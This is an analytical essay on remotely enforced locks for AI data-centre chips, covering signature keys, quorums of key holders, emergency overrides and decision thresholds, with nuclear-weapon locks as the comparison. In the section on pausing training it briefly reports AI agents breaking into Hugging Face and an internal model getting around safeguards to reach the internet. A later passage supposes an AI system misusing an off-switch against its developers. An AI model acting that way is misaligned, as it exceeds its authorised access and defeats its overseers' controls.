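On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses were there from the start, because they lie in the mathematics behind the methods. The statement does not name the algorithms, so it does not show whether the signatures proposed for chip locks are affected. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods that are designed to withstand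 quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

A weakness of this kind could be harder to fix in a chip lock than on the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. But if a chip's signature check is built into its circuits, the check can't be updated, and the owner would have to replace the chip.

The flaw would also be a common-cause failure. If all 10,000 security blocks on a chip used the same kind of signature, one method of forgery would unlock every block on every such chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage if someone stole a key but would not help against a flaw in the mathematics that all the keys share.

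Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of signature on each chip, along with blocks that use no cryptography, guards against such a flaw. An attacker who could forge one kind of licence would still have to defeat the other blocks. But the owner would need every kind of licence to keep the chip running, so each extra licensing system would add another way for a permitted run to stop.

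## Who should hold the keys to a chip lock?

A chip lock accepts any licence signed with the right private key, so whoever holds that key decides which chips may run. If one official held it, a thief who copied it could license forbidden training on every chip, and a fire that destroyed the only copy would eventually stop every chip. The official could also refuse to sign. Dividing the key among several people makes some of these failures less likely and others more likely, depending on how many of them must agree to sign.

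The number of holders who have to agree is called a quorum, written *k* of *n*. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that any quorum can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The designer picks a straight line that starts at a height of 7, such as one that rises by 3 at each step, and gives each person one point on it. The three heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points fix the line, so two people can trace it back to 7. One point fits lines with every possible starting height, so one person alone learns nothing about the key. For a quorum of three, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to fix. Newer methods let the holders produce a joint signature without putting the whole key together.

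### How many holders should have to agree?

Suppose each of three holders has a 2% chance a year of losing their share of the key and a 2% chance of having it stolen, and that these events are independent. If a licence needs all three shares, losing any one of them stops licensing, and the chance of that in a given year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. A thief would need to steal all three, and the chance of that in a given year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

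If any one holder can issue a licence, the figures are reversed. Licensing stops only if all three lose their keys, but a thief needs only one key. With a quorum of two, licensing stops if two keys are lost, and a thief needs to steal two. Each of these failures has a chance of about 0.12%.

| Rule | No licence can be issued | Thieves can issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
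| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three of three, each with a backup copy | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| Four of seven | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |

Requiring all three key holders to approve works like switches in series, and letting any one approve works like switches in parallel. Adding holders can make the lock less likely both to open when it shouldn't and to stay shut when it should open. Requiring four of seven, for example, does better on both than requiring three of three.

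Backup copies are an easier improvement. In the fourth row, each holder keeps two copies in different places, and each copy has its own assumed 2% chance of loss and of theft. Licensing then stops only if a holder loses both copies. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, but they still need one from every holder.

A quorum smaller than the whole group also gives the holders time to recover from a loss. Under a two-of-three rule, if one person reports a lost share, the other two can create a new set. If everyone checks their share once a month, licensing fails only if two people lose theirs in the same month, and the chance of that is about 0.01% a year. Theft is harder to notice, because the owner of a copied share still has it. To guard against this, the holders can replace all the shares on a schedule, which makes old copies useless without any change to the chips.

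These figures assume that the holders fail independently of one another. If all the holders kept their shares in the same model of storage device, and that model had a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that erased every share, no quorum could bring the chance of a false block below 0.1%.

### The election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic body for people who study codes and encryption, cancelled an election because decrypting the result required every part of a key and one part had been lost. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that members voted online from 17 October to 16 November to choose three directors and four officers. The voting system, Helios, encrypted every ballot, and three trustees each held part of the key.

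The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could work together to learn the outcome early or read individual votes. Two trustees submitted their parts correctly, but the third lost a key. In a notice of 21 November, IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that the result was now technically impossible to obtain.

The association voided the election and began another that day with the same candidates. It also changed the rule to two of three and promised the trustees a written procedure. heise online's *WTF* remarks that these cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out.

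The new rule gives up some of the original protection, because any two trustees can now collude. Readers made this point in the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would still stop any two from colluding and would survive the loss of two keys.

The association could hold another vote, which took a month. A chip licensing body might have no such remedy. In Petrie's off-switch, the manufacturer builds the public key into the chip's circuits. If the matching private key were lost for good, nobody could sign a new licence that the chips would accept, and they would stop permanently once they had used up their allowances. The manufacturer could build in a second public key and have someone else keep the matching private key in reserve, but thieves could then steal that one instead.

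### When a key-holder refuses

If the holders are governments, the main danger to "always" may be a refusal to sign. Backup copies do nothing about that.

Suppose three blocs of countries each hold a share, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of refusing to sign, perhaps to win a concession on trade. If all three must sign, there is a 27% chance that licensing stops. If any two are enough, the chance falls to 2.8%. This assumes the blocs decide independently, but in a crisis, two allied blocs would probably refuse together.

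A two-of-three rule also lets two blocs act against the third. They could refuse to license the third bloc's chips, or approve a training run of their own that the third bloc considered dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write rules to slow down a type of chip or AI model that mainly one country uses. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. If a decision required seven of ten votes, a state would need at least four votes to have a veto.

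If chips need signatures to keep running, any signer can veto their operation, so each extra signature required makes a false block more likely. If the signatures are needed to impose a new restriction, a veto leaves the chips running as before, and each extra signature required makes that outcome more likely.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to run a chip. Someone's chips would then stop working only if all of those states refused a licence. This would keep the states from cutting each other off, and it would still stop a thief whom none of them wanted to help. But this arrangement can't restrain the states themselves, because each could license its own forbidden training. Any limit on what they train would have to come from rules that no single state can change.

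### Rules for changing the rules

FlexHEG's guarantee processors would enforce such rules in software, so the states need a procedure for updating the rules. Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign every change.

Requiring consensus makes existing rules hard to change. If researchers discover a new danger, the approver least worried about it can block a stricter limit, and the dangerous training continues. If a limit turns out to be needlessly strict, any approver can keep it in place, and harmless training stays blocked. Adding approvers makes it harder for a few states to abuse the system, but it also slows every change.

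Each update would also expire, for example after three months, so that an owner couldn't avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. If no new update arrived before the old one expired, the chip would lock down. Expiry therefore favours "never" over "always". If every approver must agree to each update, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by withholding approval.

If each of three approvers has a 2% chance of refusing to sign any given update, quarterly updates carry a 22% chance of a lockdown within a year. Monthly updates, which Aarne and Petrie suggest for early versions so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, raise that chance to 52%. The danger is greatest if one approver has secretly found a way around the lock, because it could refuse to sign and only its own chips would keep working.

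To prevent this, a smaller number of approvers could have the power to extend the current rules when the full group can't agree on new ones. In the example, the chance of a lockdown falls to about 0.5% a year if two of three can do so, and to about 0.003% a year if any one can.

Extensions push the balance back towards "always", but they also create a loophole. After all the approvers agree on a stricter update, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring two signatures makes this harder, but with three blocs it also lets any two threaten the third with a lockdown.

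Chips could instead prove to outsiders which version they are running, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run the old rules on those. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so it could not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to future research.

Another option is to accept the veto. On this view, advanced AI could affect everyone, so its development should continue only while every major power consents. That is a deliberate choice of "never", and it would be easier to accept if a veto stopped only research and left existing services running.

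A baseline ruleset is a permanent set of simpler rules that a chip would fall back on, instead of locking down, when its current rules expired. Under the baseline, a small cluster with a slow outside connection could run anything. Chips could also keep running jobs that an authority had previously approved, such as answering questions with a model known to be safe, so a hospital using such a model could continue without interruption if negotiations failed.

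The baseline favours "always" for small or familiar jobs and "never" for large new training runs. It would let through any dangerous training that fits on a small cluster, although people could probably run such training on unlocked consumer chips. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too difficult to build into early versions of the lock. They also doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if its ordinary services kept working.

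The approvers could also adopt a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest version has no expiry dates, so owners install only the updates they like. This protects them from abusive new restrictions, but nobody can make them install a fix if the original software fails to block something it should. A ratchet would suit a system that began with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious accident, and added exceptions as people learned which kinds of training were safe.

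### Paired processors from rival blocs

Agreed rules don't help a state that suspects a rival of hiding a flaw in the processor that enforces them. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, made to the same specification by different blocs. The device would lock down if their outputs ever differed, so a bloc that had built a secret bypass into its own processor could not use it. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

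The two processors work like switches in series, so this arrangement favours "never". If each processor had a 0.1% chance a year of a fault that caused a mismatch, a cluster of 100,000 devices would have about 200 false blocks a year, compared with 100 if each device had one processor. An unintended difference in how the two designs handled an unusual input could be worse, because it might stop every device that received that input.

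A bloc could still use a hidden flaw for sabotage. Its processor alone can't allow forbidden training, but the bloc could design it to give a wrong answer on a secret signal, and the mismatch would shut down its rival's chips.

Something also has to compare the two outputs, and both sides must trust the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They guess that duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

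In a cheaper arrangement, each bloc would design the enclosures for the other's chips and would want them to be as hard to break into as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

American commanders distrusted codes held by their own government. States have had more reason to worry when a foreign government might control the lock.

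When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with 176 long-range missiles carrying 1,240 nuclear warheads, as well as bombers and thousands of smaller weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, use archives and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. An agreement that December required the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all to agree before the weapons could be used, and a special telephone was to connect them to the commander. But the ability to launch stayed in Moscow, with Russia's president and that commander, so Ukraine's refusal would not have stopped a launch.

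Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, feared that Moscow might launch missiles from Ukrainian soil and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation. He wanted a technical way to block a launch. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, confirmed that engineers could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's cooperation. By September Kravchuk had arranged to exchange codes with the general in charge of the missiles. The exchange seems to have involved no physical barrier, so it depended on the general calling Kravchuk after receiving a launch order from Moscow.

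Ukraine might have been able to replace Moscow's locks. One of its factories had made devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles, and by various estimates Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain control of a launch. About 500 cruise missiles in Ukraine had coded locks, which Bruce Blair dismissed as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers claimed Ukraine was already trying to break the codes. The officers had an interest in raising the alarm, and Sinovets and Budjeryn found such reports hard to corroborate.

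Ukraine instead agreed to give up the weapons, and by 1996 all the warheads were in Russia, according to the Belfer Center. The locks were only one reason. Keeping the weapons would have cost billions of dollars and risked sanctions, and Ukraine's leaders mostly used its claim to the weapons to bargain for compensation and promises of security.

The 1991 agreement is a warning to states that might share control of chips against relying on a quorum that exists only in a treaty. If one government holds the working key, the others' right to be consulted depends on that government's goodwill. The estimates for Ukraine also suggest that a state with a strong industry of its own may need only months to get around a lock on equipment it holds.

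### Pakistan and the American locks

Pakistan worried about the opposite failure, that its weapons wouldn't work when needed. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States debated whether to share its coded locks, or PALs, with Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that the government decided against it on legal grounds. According to that report, Pakistan also suspected that American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off Pakistan's warheads.

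Some American officials also feared that sharing the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same concern had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. The United States helped Pakistan in other ways. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) puts the cost of a secret programme to protect Pakistan's weapons at almost $100 million over six years.

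The kill switch that Pakistan feared would have let a foreign government cause a false block, and Pakistan might have discovered the switch only in a war. Pakistan could hardly have ruled out such a switch without studying the design in detail, and some American officials wanted to prevent that. Lewis mentions a friend's 1999 argument that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs so that other countries could protect their weapons.

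### China and the H20

AI chips have already raised a similar suspicion. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted restrictions on selling the company's H20 chip to China. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system. APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors* dates the summons to the week before Nvidia's public reply on 5 August.

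In that reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should. It called a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. Its example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

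The reply was also directed at Washington. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, left room for later measures such as remote kill switches. American proposals for such a switch gave China reason to suspect that one already existed.

Nvidia's denial that the H20 has a hidden switch is plausible, though Nvidia had a commercial reason to make it and a Chinese buyer can't easily check it, because the chip's design is a trade secret. Chinese engineers could take H20s apart, and Nvidia could have lost its customers in China and elsewhere if anyone had found a hidden switch.

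Much of Nvidia's argument is about switches that work without the owner's knowledge and consent. That part doesn't apply to a lock whose design is public and whose rules the owner's government has signed. The objection about a single point of failure does apply if one person or office holds the key, though requiring a quorum of keyholders can greatly reduce that danger.

### What open designs and shared keys can do

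In response to fears like Pakistan's and China's, supporters of flexHEG say that every state could inspect the design and hold a share of the keys. A state with a veto over new rules would not have to trust its rivals' intentions, because they could not impose a restriction without its signature.

Inspection may miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, both of which were public. They suggest that rival states design the system together and justify every choice, so that any choice without a good technical reason would stand out. This approach should work better for software and circuit designs, which engineers can partly check by mathematical proof, than for the physical enclosure, where there is less established science.

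A factory might also make something different from the published design. Aarne and Petrie would station observers from each bloc in the factories and have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. They would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that a state that had tampered with one batch could not arrange to buy that batch. This would take years to set up and would require rivals to let each other into some of their most valuable factories.

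Shared keys help only the states that hold them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller countries could act together as one approver, but each would have to accept what the group decided. A country with no share would be roughly where Ukraine was in 1992, because other governments would control equipment on its territory.

### Emergency overrides

An accident or another state's refusal can lock out even a state with a veto. Such a state might therefore want an emergency override, a code that unlocks its chips without the usual quorum. Suppose that requiring all three holders to sign leaves a 5.9% chance that no licence can be issued. An override that worked 95% of the time would cut the chance of a lockout to about 0.3%.

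An override gives a second way to unlock the chip, and the lock can't check whether there is really an emergency. The chip would unlock whether a government used the code because a cyberattack had disabled the licensing service or because it was losing a race to build more powerful AI. Even if the override lasted only 12 days, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

An override would let a government leave an agreement suddenly, which would weaken the main thing a lock adds to an ordinary treaty. A government can break a promise overnight, but Aarne and Petrie argue that it can't suddenly leave an agreement enforced by its chips, because it can't rewrite the rules alone. It would have to make new chips without locks, which would give other states time to react.

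They use a simple model of two rivals to estimate when a state would gain by breaking such an agreement. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *D* be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *P* the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first wins. That state gains when *W* × (1 − *D*) × *P* is greater than 1. With their example values of 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *D*, it gains if *P* is more than about 74%.

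If *P* is 60% without an override, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81, and the state does better to keep it. If the head start from an override raises *P* to 80%, breaking it is worth 1.08. These inputs are guesses, and losing the race is no better than a catastrophe in the model. If losing is less bad, a state has more reason to gamble than it does in the model.

The head start would be smaller if every state had an override and could immediately see when another state used one, because it could then unlock its own chips in response. Overrides would also help if one state had secretly defeated its lock and was vetoing any change to the rules, because the others could unlock their chips without its consent. But each state would then be held back by what its rivals might do, as it would be under a treaty without locks.

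The states could compromise by making an override take effect only after a public delay of, say, 30 days. Rivals would have that time to respond, so the promise would still bind to some extent, but the override would be useless in any emergency that could not wait.

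## Is a wrongly stopped training run as costly as a weapon that fails?

A 30-day wait for an emergency override is acceptable only if a stopped training run can wait that long. How readily a lock should stop a run also depends on how much harm it would do to stop a permitted run or allow a prohibited one.

Let *p* be the probability that a run is forbidden, *Cb* the cost of a false block and *Cr* the cost of a false release. Blocking the run is a mistake only if the run is permitted, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × *Cb*. The expected cost of allowing the run is *p* × *Cr*. Blocking has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than *Cb* / (*Cb* + *Cr*).

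A standard result in decision theory is that the threshold for stopping a run depends on how bad each possible mistake is. If allowing a forbidden run is as bad as stopping a permitted one, the lock should stop a run only if it is more likely forbidden than not. If allowing a forbidden run is a thousand times as bad, the lock should stop any run with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of being forbidden. It should then stop some runs that are almost 99.9% likely to be permitted.

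Stopping every job that the 99% test flags interrupts 10,000 permitted jobs to catch 10 forbidden ones. This policy roughly breaks even if letting a forbidden job run is 1,000 times as harmful as interrupting a permitted one. It would be a bad policy if the ratio were 100 to one, and a good one if it were 10,000 to one.

### What a stop costs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an hour on an H100 at about $5.60, based on a three-year contract with Amazon. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost about $13 million a day. A false release would have to do about $13 billion of damage to be a thousand times as costly as a one-day stop.

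Longer stops cost more, so they need stronger evidence. If a false release costs $13 billion and a false block costs only the idle chip time, the evidence thresholds are as follows.

| Length of stop | Cost of idle chips | Stop the run if the chance that it is forbidden exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $13 million | 0.1% |
| 1 week | $94 million | 0.7% |
| 6 weeks | $560 million | 4% |
| 6 months | $2.4 billion | 15% |

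A regulator could justify stopping a training run on quite weak suspicions if its inspectors could settle the case in a day, but not if the investigation took six months.

The rule also needs a value for *p*, which may be harder to estimate than the costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the cheat may be a well-resourced state, whose work would probably be difficult to classify from outside measurements. A state that knew the threshold would try to disguise its forbidden run just enough to pass. The paper suggests that physical inspections of data centres could often make up for missing technology.

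### Why the rule did not settle the nuclear dilemma

Nuclear planners treated both errors as potentially catastrophic, and the rule is little help in that case. The threshold is 25% if a false release is three times as bad as a false block, and 75% if it is a third as bad. Nobody could say which ratio was closer, because the harm from a false block depended on how an enemy would respond.

For a single weapon, a dud mattered less than an accidental detonation, because planners could allow for a dud by aiming a second missile at the same target but could not make up for a detonation. "Always" became as pressing as "never" when a single fault, or the loss of a single headquarters, could block many weapons at once.

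Wrongly blocking a single AI chip, or wrongly letting it run, matters little. Either error becomes serious only when it affects thousands of chips together. This comparison with nuclear weapons is an inference from how the two kinds of lock work, and nobody has measured the harm either error would do with chips.

### A stopped run can start again

The strongest reason to think chip locks face an easier problem is that a training run can resume from a checkpoint. A one-day stop turns a 12-day run into a 13-day one. During that day, the owner can call the regulator, show inspectors the code and ask for a new licence. A missile crew whose lock won't open may have only minutes before an incoming warhead destroys the missile.

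A false release also leaves more time to respond than a detonation, which is over at once. A forbidden run takes days or weeks, and someone then has to put the finished model to use. Officials who find out may still be able to stop the run, or seize the model if nobody has copied it. Both mistakes are easier to correct than their nuclear equivalents, so recoverability alone doesn't show whether the threshold should be high or low. Sastry and colleagues recommend controlling computing power only for risks that justify prevention, which excludes harms that a regulator can adequately deal with afterwards.

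These time scales could shrink. Aarne and Petrie consider a case in which a state that broke the rules could do catastrophic damage, or gain a decisive advantage, before anyone could respond. If other states were monitoring it almost continuously, the state might have to do this within hours. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible. If it became plausible, a lock that let chips run for days on their remaining licences would be too slow to stop the attack. A country that needed its own AI systems to respond to such an attack could not risk having them wrongly locked, even for an afternoon.

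### Anthropic's six-week delay

At least one leading developer has accepted a delay much longer than most lock faults would cause. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, for its next model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay, from November to January, will last at least six weeks. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model from theft and to bring its behaviour closer to what the company intends. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

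Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, but incidents have led OpenAI to stop training. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, forced OpenAI to pause. OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out the break-in. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

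These cases show that a pause of weeks need not ruin a developer, but Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay.

A false block would also disrupt a company more than a planned delay of the same length. Anthropic chose when to wait, did so before the run began, and could use its chips and staff for other work. A faulty lock might stop a run halfway through, and the owner might not know when the block would end.

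One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned how much Anthropic gave up, asking whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone would probably expose it. If the chips would have been busy with other work, the delay is weaker evidence of how much harm a false block does.

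In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI developers need to slow down, but that halting development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies, which had so far made ad hoc decisions.

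A lock that applied one rule to every developer would come closer to what Adler wants. It might also make each stop less harmful, because no developer would fall behind its rivals. By the same reasoning, a fault that stops only one company's chips would hurt that company more than an outage that stops everyone's. This is an inference, since neither Adler nor Amodei was talking about chip locks.

### Work that cannot wait

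Data-centre chips that train models can also run them for customers, and some customers can't wait for a lock to reopen. NVIDIA makes this danger look larger than it is when its statement against kill switches cites the use of its chips in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, because a lock meant for large training runs doesn't need to be in a scanner. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer chips and small-scale computing, and estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022.

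Even so, a hospital might rely on a model that runs in a distant data centre, on the same type of chip that trains new models. Suppose that one job in 100 on locked chips is urgent, and that wrongly stopping an urgent job does a thousand times as much harm as wrongly stopping an ordinary one. The average false block then does 11 times as much harm as it would if every job were ordinary. If a false release does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary false block, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small amount of urgent work could make a strict lock hard to justify.

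The baseline ruleset would exempt approved services, which would prevent most of this harm if the lock can recognise them. The exemption would not help with urgent new work, such as training a model on data about a disease during an epidemic.

Military use brings back the original dilemma. Aarne and Petrie discuss putting guarantee processors in military drones so that states could prove, for example, that a human has to approve certain actions. If the processor wrongly blocked an authorised order, the drone would fail as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie consider the idea quite speculative, and ask how designers could stop a country from swapping the processor for an unrestricted one when war broke out.

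They also consider having civilian chips lock down if someone puts them to military use. They write that it would be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, and harder still to tell whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Such a rule could therefore ground delivery drones by mistake.

### False blocks as a weapon

An enemy who can cause a false block can choose when it happens, while accidental ones happen at random. Suppose a country's armed forces badly need their locked chips on 10 days in a decade. An accidental false block lasting one day has about one chance in 365 of falling on one of those days, but an enemy will wait for one of them. The average harm from an accidental false block is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from a deliberate one.

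Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and, in some cases, endangering human life. They conclude that such a mechanism may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Under the decision rule, adding a lock can increase the harm from false blocks, so it is worth building only if the harm from false releases is very large.

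Aarne and Petrie describe a possible agreement that would let each bloc of countries disable much of the others' AI computing. They don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly, but the threat would give a country falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

Such a threat might keep the peace for the same reason that nuclear weapons might, but it has a similar weakness. A state that expected a war would have a reason to switch off its enemy's chips first, much as a nuclear state may be tempted to attack the other side's headquarters. This weakness is an inference, as Aarne and Petrie present the arrangement as a way to keep one country from getting too far ahead.

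### Locks that nobody accepts

Governments can refuse a lock they expect to fail them. Aarne and Petrie write that many key states might find enforced rules unacceptable simply because a rival could secretly defeat its own lock. On balance, they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if it could deal with the dangers that led states to sign it. Under such an agreement, chips would report what they were doing but would not stop. If one state broke the agreement, the others could immediately do the same.

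An agreement of that kind can't make the chips wrongly block a training run, though a mistaken accusation could still lead to sanctions. It is weaker on the "never" side because it relies on the fear of punishment, so a group that had stolen chips and didn't care about sanctions could carry on training.

Companies and individuals may also avoid a lock that gets in their way. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards channels that nobody monitors. In a 2025 survey Gomes cites, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes is writing mainly about limits on access to AI models, and supports safeguards in chips as a better option. But owners annoyed by false blocks might likewise move their work to chips without locks.

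If frequent false blocks created a market for unlocked chips, more forbidden runs would go ahead. Suppose a lock stops 90% of the forbidden runs attempted on locked chips. If a fifth of all forbidden runs moved to unlocked chips, the lock would stop only 72% of the total. Officers who disliked PALs, the locks on nuclear weapons, could not buy unlocked warheads instead.

### Which mistakes anyone would notice

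A chip lock would be tested in use far more often than a weapon's lock. Engineers can test a coded switch, a safety device or a missile separately, but they almost never test the whole sequence from an order to a nuclear explosion. Serious faults can go unnoticed for years, as the corrosion in the Polaris warheads did.

A chip does permitted work all the time. If 100,000 chips each renewed a licence twice a week, they would complete three million renewals in 15 weeks. If none failed, and the renewals were independent, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than one renewal in a million fails. They would need far longer to learn that much about a weapon lock that crews open a few times a year. But 15 weeks of renewals would not reveal a fault that appears later, such as a certificate that expires in year five.

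False releases are much harder to count than false blocks. The owner of a wrongly stopped cluster will complain within minutes, but someone who gets a forbidden run past the lock has good reason to hide it. A regulator may therefore hear constantly about false blocks and almost never learn of a false release.

Suppose the regulator learns of every false block but only one false release in 20. If a false release does a thousand times as much harm as a false block, and the regulator judges the lock by the harm it sees, false releases will seem only 50 times as harmful. The regulator will then loosen the lock too far, blocking a run only when the chance that it should be blocked is above about 2%, instead of 0.1%.

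The visible failures with nuclear weapons were mostly accidents, such as bomber crashes. A PAL that would have blocked a wartime launch might never have been discovered. Yet if Blair is right about the Minuteman codes, commanders weakened a lock because they feared false blocks, even though they had never seen one in war. Chip owners would experience actual false blocks, and their complaints would probably lead to a weaker lock. This is an inference, but Mozilla did suspend its signature checks when they began to block approved add-ons.

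Regulators can look for false releases by attacking the lock themselves, as Sandia's engineers did with early coded switches. Aarne and Petrie propose random testing that would include tampering with chips to check that they disable themselves. Outside researchers could also get randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would earn rewards for compromising the production process.

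To test the lock, a regulator could submit fake forbidden runs among the real ones without telling the people who operate it. If the lock stopped all 1,000 independent attempts, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of runs like those, though a real cheat might use a method the testers had not thought of.
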